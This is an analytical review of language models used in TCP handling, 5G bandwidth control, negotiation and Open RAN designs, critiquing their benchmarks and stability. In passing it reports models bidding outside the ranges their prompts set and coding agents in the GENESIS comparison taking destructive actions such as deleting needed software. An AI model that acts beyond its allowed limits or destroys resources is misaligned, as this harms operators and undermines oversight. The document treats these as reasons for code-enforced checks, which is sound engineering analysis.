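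### Seven hundred staged cases

The large model can only help with cases the classifier sends to it. The classifier put 10 of 16,821 test records on the wrong path, although differences between the two data collections may have made the records easier to classify. If that rate held in live traffic, it would misroute about one packet in 1,700. A routine packet sent to the slow path would usually still get through, since the large model let through 297 of 300 valid packets even though each carried a false alarm.

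Those 300 packets were part of a test of 700 cases from 16 scenarios. The table groups the scenarios by the action Han and colleagues counted as correct.

| Situation | Cases | Expected action | Matching answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stray reset during data transfer or closing | 100 | DROP | 99 |
| Malformed flags | 100 | DROP | 100 |
| Zero window after a gradual, sudden or prolonged stall | 120 | TRIGGER_PROBE | 119 |
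| Zero window with unanswered probes | 40 | RST | 39 |
| Window smaller than previously promised | 40 | DROP | 40 |
| Valid packet with a false alarm | 300 | FORWARD | 297 |

In total, the seven-billion-parameter model answered 694 of 700 cases correctly (99.14%), averaging 1,034 milliseconds per case. Smaller versions of the same model were faster but less accurate. The three-billion-parameter version got 674 right and averaged 619 milliseconds, and the 1.5-billion-parameter version got 639 right and averaged 421 milliseconds.

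The model was trained on 8,000 other cases from the same 16 scenarios, about 500 for each. The score therefore measures its performance on familiar scenarios, not on unforeseen situations, which are the main reason for using a model. Even for familiar scenarios, 40 correct answers out of 40 are compatible with a failure rate of about 7%.

The 16 test scenarios also contain no out-of-order data segments. The classifier should send many of these to the large model, because it learned what an unusual packet is mainly from out-of-order packets and altered flags.

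### What the history adds

Han and colleagues also tested how much the model's choice depended on its inputs. With the packet alone, the model chose the expected action in 29 of 700 cases (4.14%). Adding the connection state raised this to 31.00%, and adding the packet history raised it to 99.14%. They present the increase as support for giving the model the full context of the connection.

But the two lower scores are too low to measure how much information the packet and the state contain. FORWARD is the expected action in 300 of the 700 cases, so a program that always answers FORWARD scores 42.9%. A model trained on packets alone would have learned to do at least that well. The low scores suggest that a model trained on complete inputs failed when parts were missing. Measuring the value of history would require training a separate model for each set of inputs and comparing the results.

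The 4.14% figure understates how much useful information the packet contains. A program could use just three rules: drop any segment that has a reset flag or malformed flags, send a probe if the window is zero, and forward everything else. If the test packets match the descriptions of their scenarios, this program gets 620 of 700 cases right, or 88.6%, without any state or history. Whether a window reached zero gradually or suddenly makes no difference, because the expected action is a probe either way.

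The program fails only on the 40 cases with unanswered probes and the 40 with shrunken windows. These cases require history, because a single packet doesn't show how many probes went unanswered or what window the other machine advertised earlier. A program of about five rules could match every expected answer if it stored a count of unanswered probes and the previous upper limit of the window.

### When the expected answer breaks the rules

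The expected answers in these 80 cases are doubtful. The data set marks a reset as correct after several unanswered probes and a drop as correct after a shrunken window, but under the rule checker neither event is enough to justify that action.

A probe may go unanswered because it or its reply was lost. On a link that loses 20% of segments in each direction, this happens to 36% of probes, so three in a row go unanswered about 5% of the time even if the other machine is working. The standard recommends that TCP keep trying for at least 100 seconds before it gives up on unanswered data. A reset could be correct after that, but the number of failed probes isn't enough to decide this without the elapsed time.

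Han and colleagues call the shrunken window illegal. The standard strongly discourages receivers from shrinking a window, but it also requires senders to cope if one does. Suppose B acknowledges everything before byte 10,000 and offers a window of 6,000, so A may send everything before byte 16,000. A has sent everything before byte 14,000 when B acknowledges the data before byte 12,000 and cuts its window to 1,000. The usable window is what B now permits minus what A has already sent:

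12,000 + 1,000 − 14,000 = −1,000

A should now send no new data but keep resending unacknowledged data within the new limit when necessary. It should not abandon the connection just because data beyond that limit remains unacknowledged. If A drops B's segment instead, it also discards the acknowledgment of 2,000 bytes and may send another 2,000 bytes that B has no room for.

Ordinary Linux machines shrink their windows too. Brivio (2026), in *[PATCH RFC net-next 1/4] tcp* quotes another developer, Simon Baatz, who explains that Linux avoids shrinking the window by default, but announces a zero window when an incoming segment no longer fits into the receive buffer's memory. This is easy to trigger by sending many small segments to a program that doesn't read them. After a change to Linux made it happen earlier, the test suite of the database project Valkey failed because a connection no longer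 worked in both directions.

Ignoring such an announcement can stop a connection entirely. LKML's *[BUG] TCP connection deadlock under simultaneous bidirectional ICSK_ACK_NOMEM (OOM)*, a report on the Linux kernel mailing list, describes two machines that run out of buffer memory while sending to each other. Each discards incoming data and announces a zero window. But the announcement's sequence number comes after the discarded data, so the other machine drops it as out of range. Neither machine registers the other's zero window, and neither sends a probe.

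Linux developers fixed this in March 2026 with a set of patches, recorded in Patchew's *[PATCH net-next v3 0/6] tcp* (2026). Mature TCP code evidently still has gaps in rare situations, but the developers could trace the fault to particular lines, correct them for every connection and add tests for the new behaviour. Retraining a model on corrected labels doesn't give comparable assurance that a fault is fixed.

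The expected response to stray resets is questionable as well. The model should ignore all 100 resets in the test, so a model that ignored every reset would get a perfect score. If the other machine had crashed and restarted, such a model would keep the dead connection open and continue resending data.

As part of its protection against forged resets, TCP also has a fixed rule for many resets that seem to contradict a healthy connection. If the reset's sequence number is within the window but isn't exactly the next one expected, the machine sends an acknowledgment called a challenge ACK. A peer that really has lost the connection answers with a reset that has the exact number. The machine therefore finds out from the peer whether the connection is lost, while Smart-TCP's model has to guess from the history.

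The 99.14% therefore measures agreement with the data set's labels, some of which conflict with the standard. A program that never reset a connection solely because probes went unanswered, and never dropped a segment for shrinking the window, would disagree with all 80 doubtful labels. It could score at most 88.6%, less than the 91.29% of the smallest model in the test. The seven-billion-parameter model gave the expected answer in 79 of the 80 cases. In a live connection, the rule checker would have to block those resets and drops unless something else in the connection's state justified them.

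### Transfers over a lossy link

Lossy transfers avoid the label problem because a file either arrives or doesn't. Besides the lossless transfers, Han and colleagues ran 200 transfers of each size over a simulated link that lost 20% of segments, with the models making decisions as the segments arrived.

| Transfer size | Segment loss | Completed | Failed transfers | Failures expected from the retransmission limit |
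|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 KiB | 0% | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| 32 KiB | 20% | 96.5% | 7 | 7.2 |
| 128 KiB | 0% | 98.0% | 4 | 0 |
| 128 KiB | 20% | 80.5% | 39 | 26.8 |

The last column is an estimate based on one setting in the software, a limit of three retransmissions per segment. With the original transmission, each segment gets four attempts. If the network loses each attempt independently with probability 0.2, all four fail with probability

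0.2^4 = 0.0016

Han and colleagues don't state the segment size. At 1,460 bytes, a 32 KiB transfer needs 23 segments and a 128 KiB transfer needs 90. The chance that at least one segment runs out of attempts is

1 − (1 − 0.0016)^23 = 3.6%

1 − (1 − 0.0016)^90 = 13.4%

The number of retransmissions supports the assumed size. A segment needs 0.2 + 0.04 + 0.008 = 0.248 retransmissions on average, so 200 transfers of 23 segments each should need about 1,141. The actual total was 1,142.

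This close match also suggests that the simulated link lost few or no acknowledgments. If it had lost 20% of them too, 36% of attempts would have failed, and about 32% of the 32 KiB transfers would have run out of attempts. Cumulative acknowledgments could have made up for some of the lost ones, but only if several segments were in flight at once. Smart-TCP would probably fail more often on a real link that loses 20% of segments in both directions.

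The retransmission limit alone is enough to explain the failures at 32 KiB, because the software would have abandoned about seven transfers even if the models had made every decision correctly.

For 128 KiB, the limit explains about 27 of the 39 failures. If 2% of transfers also fail for reasons unrelated to loss, as they did on the perfect link, the expected number rises to about 30. With that expected number, 39 or more failures would occur by chance about one time in 20, so the remaining gap could be due to chance, or the agents could be making more mistakes when segments go missing.

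Three retransmissions is a very low limit. Under the standard, TCP should treat roughly that many as the first sign of trouble on the path and warn the application. With a timeout that starts at one second and doubles each time, Smart-TCP's limit would end the connection after 15 seconds. Waiting for the recommended 100 seconds would allow six retransmissions. A segment would then fail with probability 0.2^7, and only about one 128 KiB transfer in 870 would run out of attempts. Raising this limit would probably prevent more failures than improving the model.

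It wouldn't make the transfers much faster, because the model calls probably cause most of the delay. Goodput, the rate at which useful data arrives, was around 1 KiB per second, so 128 KiB takes about two minutes.

### Failures on a perfect link

The retransmission limit can't as easily explain the four 128 KiB transfers that failed at zero loss, because the network delivered every segment. The 200 transfers took about 54,000 decisions, at 90 segments per transfer and about three model calls per segment. Four failures is one per about 13,500 decisions, a rate far too low to show up in the earlier test of single packets.

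A wrong decision could have caused them, but so could the delay itself. While a model call is running, new events wait in a queue and the timers continue to run. Suppose A sends a segment at time zero with a one-second timeout:

- B's model needs about 0.32 seconds to produce the acknowledgment.
- The acknowledgment reaches A just after A's model has started on another event, so it waits until about 0.64 seconds.
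- A's model then needs another 0.32 seconds to process it, which takes until about 0.96 seconds.

This leaves 40 milliseconds. If one more event is ahead in the queue, the timer expires and A resends a segment that B already has. If this happens repeatedly to the same segment, A uses up its three retransmissions and ends the connection even though no packet was lost.

Even without a queue, a single call to the large model can take longer than the one-second minimum retransmission timeout that Paxson recommends. Ten measured calls took between 0.86 and 1.32 seconds. Ordinary code could prevent some retransmissions by searching the queue for an acknowledgment before resending.

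The queue also limits what the rule checker can catch. Suppose the large model decides to reset a connection after a long zero window, and B's announcement of a larger window arrives during the call. If the software updates the connection state only when it takes an event from the queue, the checker works from the same outdated state as the model. A premature probe would do little harm, but a reset can't be undone, so the software should read any waiting segments before the check.

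Han and colleagues suggest running the large model asynchronously, so the rest of the connection doesn't have to wait for it. This would shorten the queue, but more of the model's decisions would arrive after the situation had changed.

### Two copies of the same agent

In all these transfers, Smart-TCP communicated with another copy of itself in a simulator. In later work, Han and colleagues plan to build Smart-TCP into an operating-system kernel or a fast TCP implementation outside the kernel, and to measure how well it keeps its state synchronised under realistic workloads.

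Two copies of an agent have the same training and the same rules, so they may misread the protocol in the same way and still complete a transfer. A Linux machine wouldn't share those errors. It might, for example, shrink its window when memory runs short, and Smart-TCP would have to adjust.

Linux developers test such behaviour with packetdrill, a tool that feeds scripted packets to a TCP implementation and checks its replies. The March 2026 patches included new packetdrill scripts for shrunken windows. If Han and colleagues connected Smart-TCP to a real network interface, they could run similar scripts against it and compare its replies with those the standard requires.

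## 5G bandwidth control: a model that tunes a controller

Smart-TCP calls a language model for every step of a connection, so it is slow even when every decision is right. A model can instead stay outside the fast loop and adjust the settings of the code that runs the loop. *Symbiotic Agents* (Chatzistefanidis and Nikaein, 2025) tried this on a 5G test network. The paper uses the term "symbiotic agent" for a language model paired with a conventional control or optimization program.

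A 5G base station divides its capacity into resource blocks, which are small pieces of frequency and time. An operator can reserve a share of them for a slice, a virtual network that serves one customer or type of traffic. How much data a share can carry depends on the radio channel. In the test network, the whole cell carried 120 Mbps (megabits per second) in good conditions and 30 Mbps where coverage was poor. A slice that needs 20 Mbps therefore takes about 17% of the blocks in the first case and 67% in the second.

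### One equation, one setting

A proportional controller, which makes larger corrections for larger errors, keeps adjusting the slice's share:

new share = current share + K × (target throughput − measured throughput)

The share is a percentage of the cell's resource blocks, and K is a setting called the gain. Suppose a share of 10% delivers 12 Mbps and the target is 20 Mbps. The error is 8 Mbps, so a gain of 0.3 raises the share to 12.4% and a gain of 0.7 raises it to 15.6%. The calculation takes about a microsecond, and throughput responds about 5 milliseconds later.

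Control engineers would usually call this integral control because the corrections add up over time, which lets the controller remove the error completely.

The language model changes only the gain. Each time the controller has met three to five targets, the software calculates the average number of corrections it needed. If the average is above two, the software sends that average to the model, along with the last ten gains and their averages. The prompt instructions are to keep moving the gain in the same direction if that has helped, and otherwise to reverse direction. The controller uses the old gain until the model responds.

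The published example run went as follows:

| Channel | Gain | Average corrections per target | Model's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.3 | 5 | raises gain to 0.7 |
| Good | 0.7 | 1 to 2 | no call needed |
| Worse | 0.7 | 3.5 | raises gain to 1.1 |
| Worse | 1.1 | more than 2 | raises gain to 1.5 |
| Worse | 1.5 | 1 | no call needed |

The record of past gains helped a little. Without it, GPT-4o needed an average of 3.1 attempts to find a suitable gain. It needed 2.7 with ten entries and 2.0 with 100, but with 100 entries each call took 1.1 seconds instead of about 0.5.

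### Seventy-eight drives

For the main test, Chatzistefanidis and Nikaein used the test network to replay channel recordings from 78 moving vehicles. The target was a steady 20 Mbps, with a tolerance of 5 Mbps either way. The table gives the root-mean-square error (an average that gives large errors extra weight) for some of the set-ups.

| Set-up | Error | Corrections to converge | Time to converge | Time per model call |
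|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B tunes the controller | 4.4 Mbps | 1.5 | 8 ms | 82 ms |
| GPT-4o tunes the controller | 4.5 Mbps | 1.6 | 8 ms | about 450 ms |
| Controller alone, tuned by hand | 4.5 Mbps | 2.0 | 10 ms | none |
| Llama 3.1 8B tunes the controller | 4.8 Mbps | 1.5 | 8 ms | 135 ms |
| Llama 3.2 1B tunes the controller | 11.8 Mbps | 59.5 | 300 ms | 69 ms |
| Controller alone, untuned | 12.0 Mbps | 61.0 | 305 ms | none |
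| GPT-4o alone | 12.8 Mbps | 1.8 | 1,810 ms | about 450 ms |
| Gemma 2 2B tunes the controller | 21.7 Mbps | 45.6 | 228 ms | 98 ms |
| Llama 3.1 8B alone | 48.0 Mbps | 3.4 | 476 ms | 135 ms |

GPT-4o's error fell by almost two thirds when it tuned the controller instead of setting the bandwidth share itself. The same change cut Llama 3.1 8B's error to a tenth of what it had been. The paper's headline figure, a fivefold reduction, lies between the two.

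The controller's convergence time of 8 milliseconds covers only its corrections and excludes the model call that set the gain. GPT-4o alone took 1,810 milliseconds for 1.8 corrections, which implies about a second per call, but the table lists 450 milliseconds per call. At that speed, GPT-4o would converge in roughly 820 milliseconds, still about 100 times as long as the controller takes.

Throughput may also have gone outside the 5 Mbps tolerance, although Chatzistefanidis and Nikaein suggest in a footnote that an error of 4.5 Mbps means it stayed within it. If the errors followed a normal distribution around zero, throughput would have been outside the tolerance about a quarter of the time.

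The hand-tuned controller used a fixed gain of 0.75 on all 78 routes and did as well as the best models. The models therefore removed the need to choose a gain by hand, but adapting the gain during the drive brought no measurable benefit.

Two small models failed at tuning the controller. Llama 3.2 1B left it almost exactly as slow as the untuned one, while Gemma 2 2B nearly doubled the untuned controller's error. The paper's discussion of accuracy mentions only Llama as an exception. The paper doesn't report which gains Gemma set, but excessively high gains could cause an error this large.

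### When a gain is too high

Let g be the change in throughput for each percentage point of share. An error e makes the controller change the share by K × e, which changes throughput by gK × e. The next error is therefore

e − gK × e = (1 − gK) × e

Each correction multiplies the error by 1 − gK. The error shrinks only if this factor is between −1 and 1, so the loop is stable only if gK is between 0 and 2. When gK is between 0 and 1, throughput approaches the target from one side. When gK is between 1 and 2, throughput overshoots the target by a smaller amount each time. Above 2, the overshoots grow.

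In the test cell, g is 1.2 when 100% of the blocks deliver 120 Mbps, and 0.3 when they deliver 30 Mbps. The next table shows the factor for four gains.

| Gain | Good channel (g = 1.2) | Poor channel (g = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 (untuned) | 0.88 | 0.97 |
| 0.75 (tuned by hand) | 0.10 | 0.78 |
| 1.5 (end of the example run) | −0.80 | 0.55 |
| 2.0 | −1.40 | 0.40 |

A gain of 0.75 is stable in both channels and very fast in the good one, which helps explain why a fixed gain did so well. A gain of 1.5 is better in the poor channel but oscillates in the good one.

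Suppose a vehicle leaves an area of poor coverage, where its slice needed 66.7% of the blocks to get 20 Mbps. The channel recovers, and the same share now delivers 80 Mbps. With a gain of 0.75, the next two corrections bring throughput to 26 and then 20.6 Mbps. With a gain of 1.5, the first correction would take the share below zero, so the slice gets no blocks. Throughput then goes to 36, 7.2, 30.2, 11.8, 26.6, 14.8 and 24.2 Mbps, the first value within the tolerance. Reaching it takes eight corrections, or about 40 milliseconds.

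With a gain of 2.0, the controller would never settle. The share would alternate between 0% and 40%, and throughput between 0 and 48 Mbps. The average of 24 Mbps is within the tolerance, so a monitor that recorded only one-second averages would report the slice as healthy. The controller would fail this way even though it performed every calculation correctly.

### A limit in the prompt is only a request

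The paper's main text allows the model to choose any gain above zero. The prompt in the appendix instructs the model to choose a value between 0.5 and 1.5 in steps of 0.1, and includes a warning that high gains can cause oscillation. But a model can ignore a prompt, and the paper describes no code that rejects a gain outside this range. Chatzistefanidis and Nikaein leave programs that check every numeric action to future work.

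The range of gains also suits only this cell. At a gain of 1.5, gK reaches 1.8 in the good channel, just below the limit of 2. A cell with a peak of 600 Mbps would have g = 6 and need a gain below 0.33, so every value the prompt allows would make it unstable. Delay shrinks the safe range further. If each correction used a measurement one step old, gK would have to stay below 1, and any gain above 0.83 would be unstable even in the test cell.

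The model also has too little information to recognize an excessive gain, because the number of corrections it is given rises whether the gain is too low or too high. In its record at the end of the example run, higher gains have meant fewer corrections. If the channel then recovered and a gain of 1.5 needed eight corrections, the prompt's rule would favour raising the gain again. The low average errors on the 78 routes suggest that most models handled such recoveries, or that the requested range protected them. A loop that never settles produces no count, so the software would also need to limit the number of corrections and, at that limit, call the model or restore a safe gain.

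Simple code can do better. If the error changes sign after every correction, the gain is too high. A cap of 0.83 would prevent overshoot in both of the test cell's channels. A program could also calculate the gain directly. Dividing the measured throughput by the current share gives roughly g, and a gain of 1/g moves the share to the right value in one correction. In the recovery example, g is 80 / 66.7 = 1.2. Real measurements are noisy, and a slice with little traffic won't use its full share, so an engineer would make smaller corrections and ignore periods of low demand.

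Chatzistefanidis and Nikaein didn't test a program like this. They compared the controller with two learning methods, Bayesian optimization and Q-learning, but these set the share directly and did much worse. The experiment therefore shows that a model can tune this controller, but not that tuning it requires a model.

*Large Language Models in the Loop* (Du and Chan, 2026), a survey of language models in control loops, sets out when this arrangement can be safe. The inner loop must be stable at the ideal setting and tolerate disturbances, and the model's settings must stay within a known distance of the ideal. The system then stays near its target, at a distance that grows with the model's error. Du and Chan call this a design template rather than a theorem, and say the lack of formal stability proofs is the field's central open problem. Without a limit in code, the 5G design doesn't meet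 the condition on the model's settings. *From RAN Control to Agentic Intelligence* (Aroua, Aravanis and colleagues, 2026) describes a later design by a larger team that includes both EURECOM researchers. In that design, software tests settings in a simulated copy of the network before using them.

### Newer models, harder controllers

More recent models still choose bad gains when the problem is harder. Shou, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *A Physics-Informed Framework for PID Tuning of Chemical Processes*, had models set three gains at once for 200 simulated processes that respond with a delay. A simulation tested each proposal, which passed if the process overshot its target by less than 15%, settled within 5% of it and ended within 1% of it. After a failure, the model received a description of the problem and could try again.

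Even with these corrections, DeepSeek-V4-Flash succeeded in 75% to 89% of cases and Qwen3.7-Plus in 77% to 79%. A fine-tuned model with only 0.6 billion parameters got 94.0% right on its first attempt. As with Smart-TCP's small model, ordinary code supplied the right answers for training, in this case using a standard tuning formula. Further training gave the lowest possible reward to gains that made the control loop unstable. The formula requires a mathematical description of the process, which a plant engineer may not have.

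The simulation matters more for safety than the choice of model, because a proposal it rejects never reaches the plant. Shou and colleagues also describe an earlier study in which a model failed to regulate a water tank when it controlled the tank directly. A model that adjusted the controller's gains improved the response under normal conditions but made irregular changes when a sensor drifted. Checking the gains alone wouldn't catch that problem, because the controller would be acting on a false measurement.

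### Giving negotiators an interval

In their second design, Chatzistefanidis and Nikaein put the exact calculation before the model. Several companies share a cell, and each has a language model that negotiates a common throughput on its behalf. Another model mediates for the network operator. Before the talks begin, an optimizer estimates the best compromise by maximizing a score:

−α Σ(xᵢ − dᵢ)² − γ Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² − β(x̄ − t)²

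Here dᵢ is the throughput company i wants, xᵢ is its proposed value, x̄ is the average proposal and t is the operator's target. The three terms, weighted by α, γ and β, penalize distance from the companies' wishes, disagreement between the companies and distance from the operator's target.

The optimizer uses gradient descent, which changes the values in small steps that improve the score. It runs 100 times with slightly different starting wishes and calculates a 95% confidence interval for the average result. The software adds this interval to every model's prompt, with an instruction to bid inside it or justify bidding outside it.

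| Model | Average error alone | Average error with interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.0 Mbps | 0.6 Mbps |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.3 Mbps | 0.7 Mbps |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.5 Mbps | 1.3 Mbps |

The well-tuned optimizer had an error of 0.9 Mbps without any model, so most of the improvement comes from telling the models roughly what the answer is. GPT-4o reduced the error by a further 0.3 Mbps, but this took about 10 seconds of negotiation, while the optimizer finishes in less than a millisecond. The models are more useful because they can turn a request such as "minimize costs" into a number and explain a compromise to the people who have to accept it, which the error doesn't measure.

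The models are also only asked to stay within the interval. In a published log, the interval was 62 to 70 Mbps, but the two companies' models bid 50 and 75. The mediator then proposed 65. Code could have rejected both bids or moved them to the nearest permitted value.

The interval shows how precisely the runs estimate the average result, not the range of fair agreements. Its half-width is 1.96 × s / √R, where s is the standard deviation of the results and R is the number of runs. If the interval from 62 to 70 came from 100 runs, s was about 20 Mbps, which means many individual runs ended far outside the interval. Four times as many runs would halve the interval, even if the companies disagreed just as much.

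An optimizer can be wrong too. With poor settings, its error was 22.0 Mbps, worse than any of the models negotiating alone. The settings printed in the paper's appendix also seem unsuitable. They give α and γ the same value, 7, and at the maximum of the score each company's distance from the average is

xᵢ − x̄ = α / (α + γ) × (dᵢ − d̄)

where d̄ is the average wish. With equal weights, the optimizer removes only half of the disagreement. Two companies that want 50 and 100 Mbps would remain 25 Mbps apart, but the program reports a result only when every value is within 0.5 Mbps of the average. It would stop after 1,000 steps without one. The researchers presumably used other settings in their tests.

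### What the 44% saving includes

Chatzistefanidis and Nikaein combined both designs in a demonstration on one vehicle route. Three companies negotiated the throughput, and a tuned controller delivered it. The system used 44.43% fewer resource blocks than a fixed target of 55 Mbps did.

Much of this saving came from providing less service. When the channel deteriorated, the cell could deliver at most 30 Mbps, and the fixed target kept all the cell's blocks busy. The companies' models agreed on 13 Mbps instead. At 300 seconds they decided this was too little to satisfy users and switched the service off until the channel improved, about 100 seconds later. This may be a sensible business decision, but the 44% figure doesn't show that the agents delivered the same service with fewer resources.

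### Will better models still need an optimizer?

Chatzistefanidis and Nikaein argue that they always will, because "next-token sampling remains stochastic and cannot yield deterministic error bounds". Their experiments can't establish this. None of the models in the bandwidth test is newer than 2024, and the strongest models of late 2026 would probably make better numerical decisions.

In a separate comparison where GPT-4o set the share itself, a record of 150 past actions cut its error from 17.5 to 8.8 Mbps, close to the controller's 7.7 Mbps. GPT-4o still took 1.1 seconds per decision.

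Randomness is also a weak argument, because a process with some randomness can still be reliable enough for a given job, as the million-step puzzle showed. The controller's guarantee holds only while gK is between 0 and 2, and in this design the language model chooses K.

Speed is a better reason to keep the controller. The test network responds to a correction within 5 milliseconds, whereas the fastest model that tuned successfully needed 82 milliseconds per call. Faster models could close this gap, but code that runs in a microsecond would still use less compute, and engineers can analyse its stability. *Reflection-Driven Self-Optimization 6G Agentic AI RAN via Simulation-in-the-Loop Workflows* (2025) likewise finds that a model's direct answers are less precise than those of mathematical solvers on problems with many continuous variables, such as setting the transmission power of many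 neighbouring cells.

Better models may instead write the optimizer. *Agentic Wireless Optimization* (2026) describes agents that turn a written request into a mathematical problem, call a solver, or write an algorithm and revise it after numerical tests. An agent could work out the gain rule for a new cell this way, and engineers could check the rule once before the network used it. The control loop would still run an exact program but could do so without the language model.

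## Keeping the model outside the fast loop: Open RAN designs and operators' practice

In the bandwidth experiment, the language model tuned one setting of one controller in a single cell. In a larger network, Open RAN offers a place to put a model for each of its time classes. The non-real-time controller hosts programs called rApps, and the near-real-time controller hosts xApps. Researchers are also testing dApps, which run inside the base station and handle the real-time loops.

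Three interfaces connect these parts. A1 carries policies from the slower controller to the faster one, E2 carries commands from the faster controller to the base stations, and O1 carries slower management changes, such as switching a cell off.

Recent designs divide the work between model and code differently. In AgentRAN, models keep choosing settings while the network runs. In A1GENT, a model translates the operator's goal into numbers for other programs to follow. In GENESIS, models write and test radio software before anyone uses it.

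### AgentRAN: choosing targets while the network runs

*AgentRAN* (Elkael, D'Oro and colleagues, 2025) used three agents to control the uplink, the traffic from devices to the network, in a private 5G cell. All three ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 without extra training. A manager agent split each operator request into one instruction for an agent that controlled transmission power and another for an agent that limited throughput.

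About once a second, the power agent calls a network function to set a target signal-to-noise ratio for each device. The fast loop runs in a dApp, which is ordinary code. In every uplink slot, the dApp compares the actual ratio with the target and sends the device a command to change its power by −1, 0, +1 or +3 decibels (dB).

The test used two fixed broadband connections and a battery-powered camera.

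| Time | Operator's request | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0–300 s | Maximize total throughput | About 20 Mbps per device |
| 300–600 s | Emergency: at least 30 Mbps for the camera | 30–40 Mbps, with one brief drop below 30 |
| After 600 s | Save the camera's battery | About 200 milliwatts less than in the emergency |

The drop came about 50 seconds into the emergency. The throughput agent had begun to raise the limit on the broadband connections, which did no harm at first but then pushed the camera below its minimum. The agent detected this in the next measurements and cut the limit sharply, and the camera recovered. The agent had caused the breach it corrected, during what the operator had called a life emergency, although Elkael and colleagues present the episode as effective closed-loop control.

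This was within the agent's limits, which let it set any cap between 3 and 100 Mbps. The three devices had shared about 60 Mbps before the emergency. If the total stayed the same, the camera would miss its target whenever the broadband connections together used more than 30 Mbps. Ordinary code could block any increase in the cap unless the camera had a safe margin, and restore the last good cap if throughput fell.

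The power agent could change its target by at most 3 dB per step, so crossing its full range from 18 to −15 dB would take 11 steps. This limit leaves time to notice a wrong decision but delays correct changes equally.

Elkael and colleagues repeated the experiment ten times, and the manager's instructions contained the necessary information every time. This result is still compatible with a failure rate of about 26%.

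AgentRAN can also use a language model to replace a fast program that has stopped working well. In a second test, a decision tree predicted every 100 milliseconds whether a device would disturb another operator's network within the next second. It was right 97% of the time on a familiar route but only 43% of the time on part of a new one. An agent detected the additional interference alerts and started retraining, and the new tree was right 95% of the time on both routes. The language model didn't have to make the fast predictions, but the network caused interference until the new tree was ready.

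Elkael and colleagues acknowledge that the same network state can lead to slightly different actions. They leave open whether natural-language control can meet the requirements of production networks, especially for safety-critical functions.

### A1GENT: one request from words to commands

*Agentic Open RAN* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents A1GENT, which is designed to keep the model's decisions further from the radio. An rApp uses Gemini 2.5 Flash to turn the operator's goal into policies, which are lists of named values such as a throughput target. Three xApps carry out the policies by moving users with poor service to better cells, spreading load between cells, and putting idle cells to sleep. The xApps run once a second and keep using the last policy if no new one arrives, so a slow model call doesn't stop them.

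Take an example from the paper, in which an operator wants to protect phone 1 and keep cells below 85% of their capacity:

1. The model chooses an overall priority, such as user quality, load or energy.
2. It turns the request into numbers between a cautious and an aggressive preset. Two of the formulas are given below.
3. Code forces each value into its permitted range, limits how quickly it can change, checks its format and publishes the policy with a version number. If the model misses its deadline or returns an invalid answer, a simple fallback rule supplies the values.
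4. The xApps compare the policy with current measurements and propose actions.
5. Code merges the proposals, checks them against limits and timers, and sends the commands.

The formulas for step 2 are

throughput target = 0.3 + w_quality × (0.8 − 0.3) Mbps

offset step = 0.5 + w_load × (1.5 − 0.5) dB

The offset is a bias that makes phones move to a neighbouring cell sooner or later than they otherwise would. With weights of 0.8 for quality and 0.4 for load, the target is 0.7 Mbps and the offset changes in steps of 0.9 dB. If phone 1 gets less than 0.7 Mbps and has been in its cell for the minimum time, the quality xApp proposes moving it to a neighbour with spare capacity. If a cell is too full and a neighbour has room, the load xApp proposes changing the offset between them by one step. The offset must stay between −6 and 6 dB, so starting from zero, a seventh step in the same direction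 would exceed the limit.

Unlike the gain limits in the bandwidth experiment, these limits are part of the code. But they don't ensure that the values match what the operator wanted. The load xApp acts once a cell reaches its threshold. If the model copies the operator's 85% limit into the threshold field, the xApp will act only when the cell has already broken that limit. The value could still pass every check, because it has the right format and may well be in the permitted range.

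Conflicts between the xApps are settled in a fixed order, with energy first, then user quality, then load. If the quality xApp proposes moving phone 1 to a nearly empty cell and the energy xApp proposes putting that cell to sleep, the energy proposal takes priority and phone 1 keeps its poor connection for now. The fixed order makes the result repeatable, and deciding first which cells stay on may prevent phones from moving to a cell that is about to sleep. But this order is poorly suited to a request to protect phone 1. Choosing user quality as the overall priority in step 1 doesn't directly help, because that changes the policy values but not the order.

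The xApps are also less deterministic than Li and colleagues suggest, since the pseudo-code for all three includes optional model calls. In the quality xApp, only code can decide that a phone needs to move, though the model can choose the destination cell. The energy xApp gives the model more power, because it proposes sleep if its measurements show that a cell is idle or if the model recommends sleep. The model alone can therefore propose switching off a busy cell, and that proposal takes priority over any attempt to protect users. Waiting periods and a minimum number of active cells limit the damage, but it would be safer to require both an idle cell and the model's recommendation. The model could then no longer cause a shutdown by itself, though it could still prevent one.

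Li and colleagues compared A1GENT with a standard handover rule in a simulation with nine cells and 20 users. During a simulated emergency, throughput for the slowest users (the 10th percentile) rose 20%, from 0.280 to 0.336 Mbps, while throughput for the fastest (the 90th percentile) fell by more than half, from 2.230 to 1.080 Mbps. An operator may want this tradeoff in an emergency. The share of measurements below 0.10 Mbps, which the paper counts as outages, fell from 6.4% to 4.9% over the first 300 seconds.

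The comparison doesn't include the same xApps with policies that a person wrote in advance, so some or all of the improvement could come from the ordinary code.

### GENESIS: writing the program in advance

*GENESIS* (Aghayev, Elkael and colleagues, 2026) uses agents to add features to 5G software. The agents read the official specification, plan the change, write the code and test it in simulation, then with emulated radio channels, and finally on real radios. A person approves the plan before coding starts. Small programs called hooks inspect the agents' tool calls and can block unsafe ones before they reach the equipment.

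The main test was to add a standard measurement, the average number of phones connected to a cell. For comparison, Aghayev and colleagues gave the same task to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with the same scripts and test equipment but no specialist agents, hooks or staged tests.

| Set-up | Model | Successes in five trials | Median time | Cost per trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GENESIS | Claude Opus 4.7 | 5 | 44 minutes | $28.36 |
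| GENESIS | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3 | 93 minutes | $17.18 |
| Claude Code alone | Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 | 78 minutes | $43.76 |
| Claude Code alone | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 113 minutes | $18.73 |

A trial failed if the agent used up its context window or did something destructive, such as deleting software the experiments needed. With Opus 4.7, the difference between five successes and none is too large to plausibly be chance. The difference between the two models within GENESIS could easily be chance, and five successes in five trials are compatible with a failure rate of up to 45%. Success also required a human reviewer to accept the work, so these aren't success rates for unsupervised agents.

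The second task was conditional handover, in which the network sends a phone instructions for changing cells in advance, and the phone carries them out when its own measurements meet a condition. In an ordinary handover, the phone changes cells as soon as the network tells it to. Conditional handover finishes the slow decision before speed is needed, much as a network does when it keeps its language model outside the fast loop.

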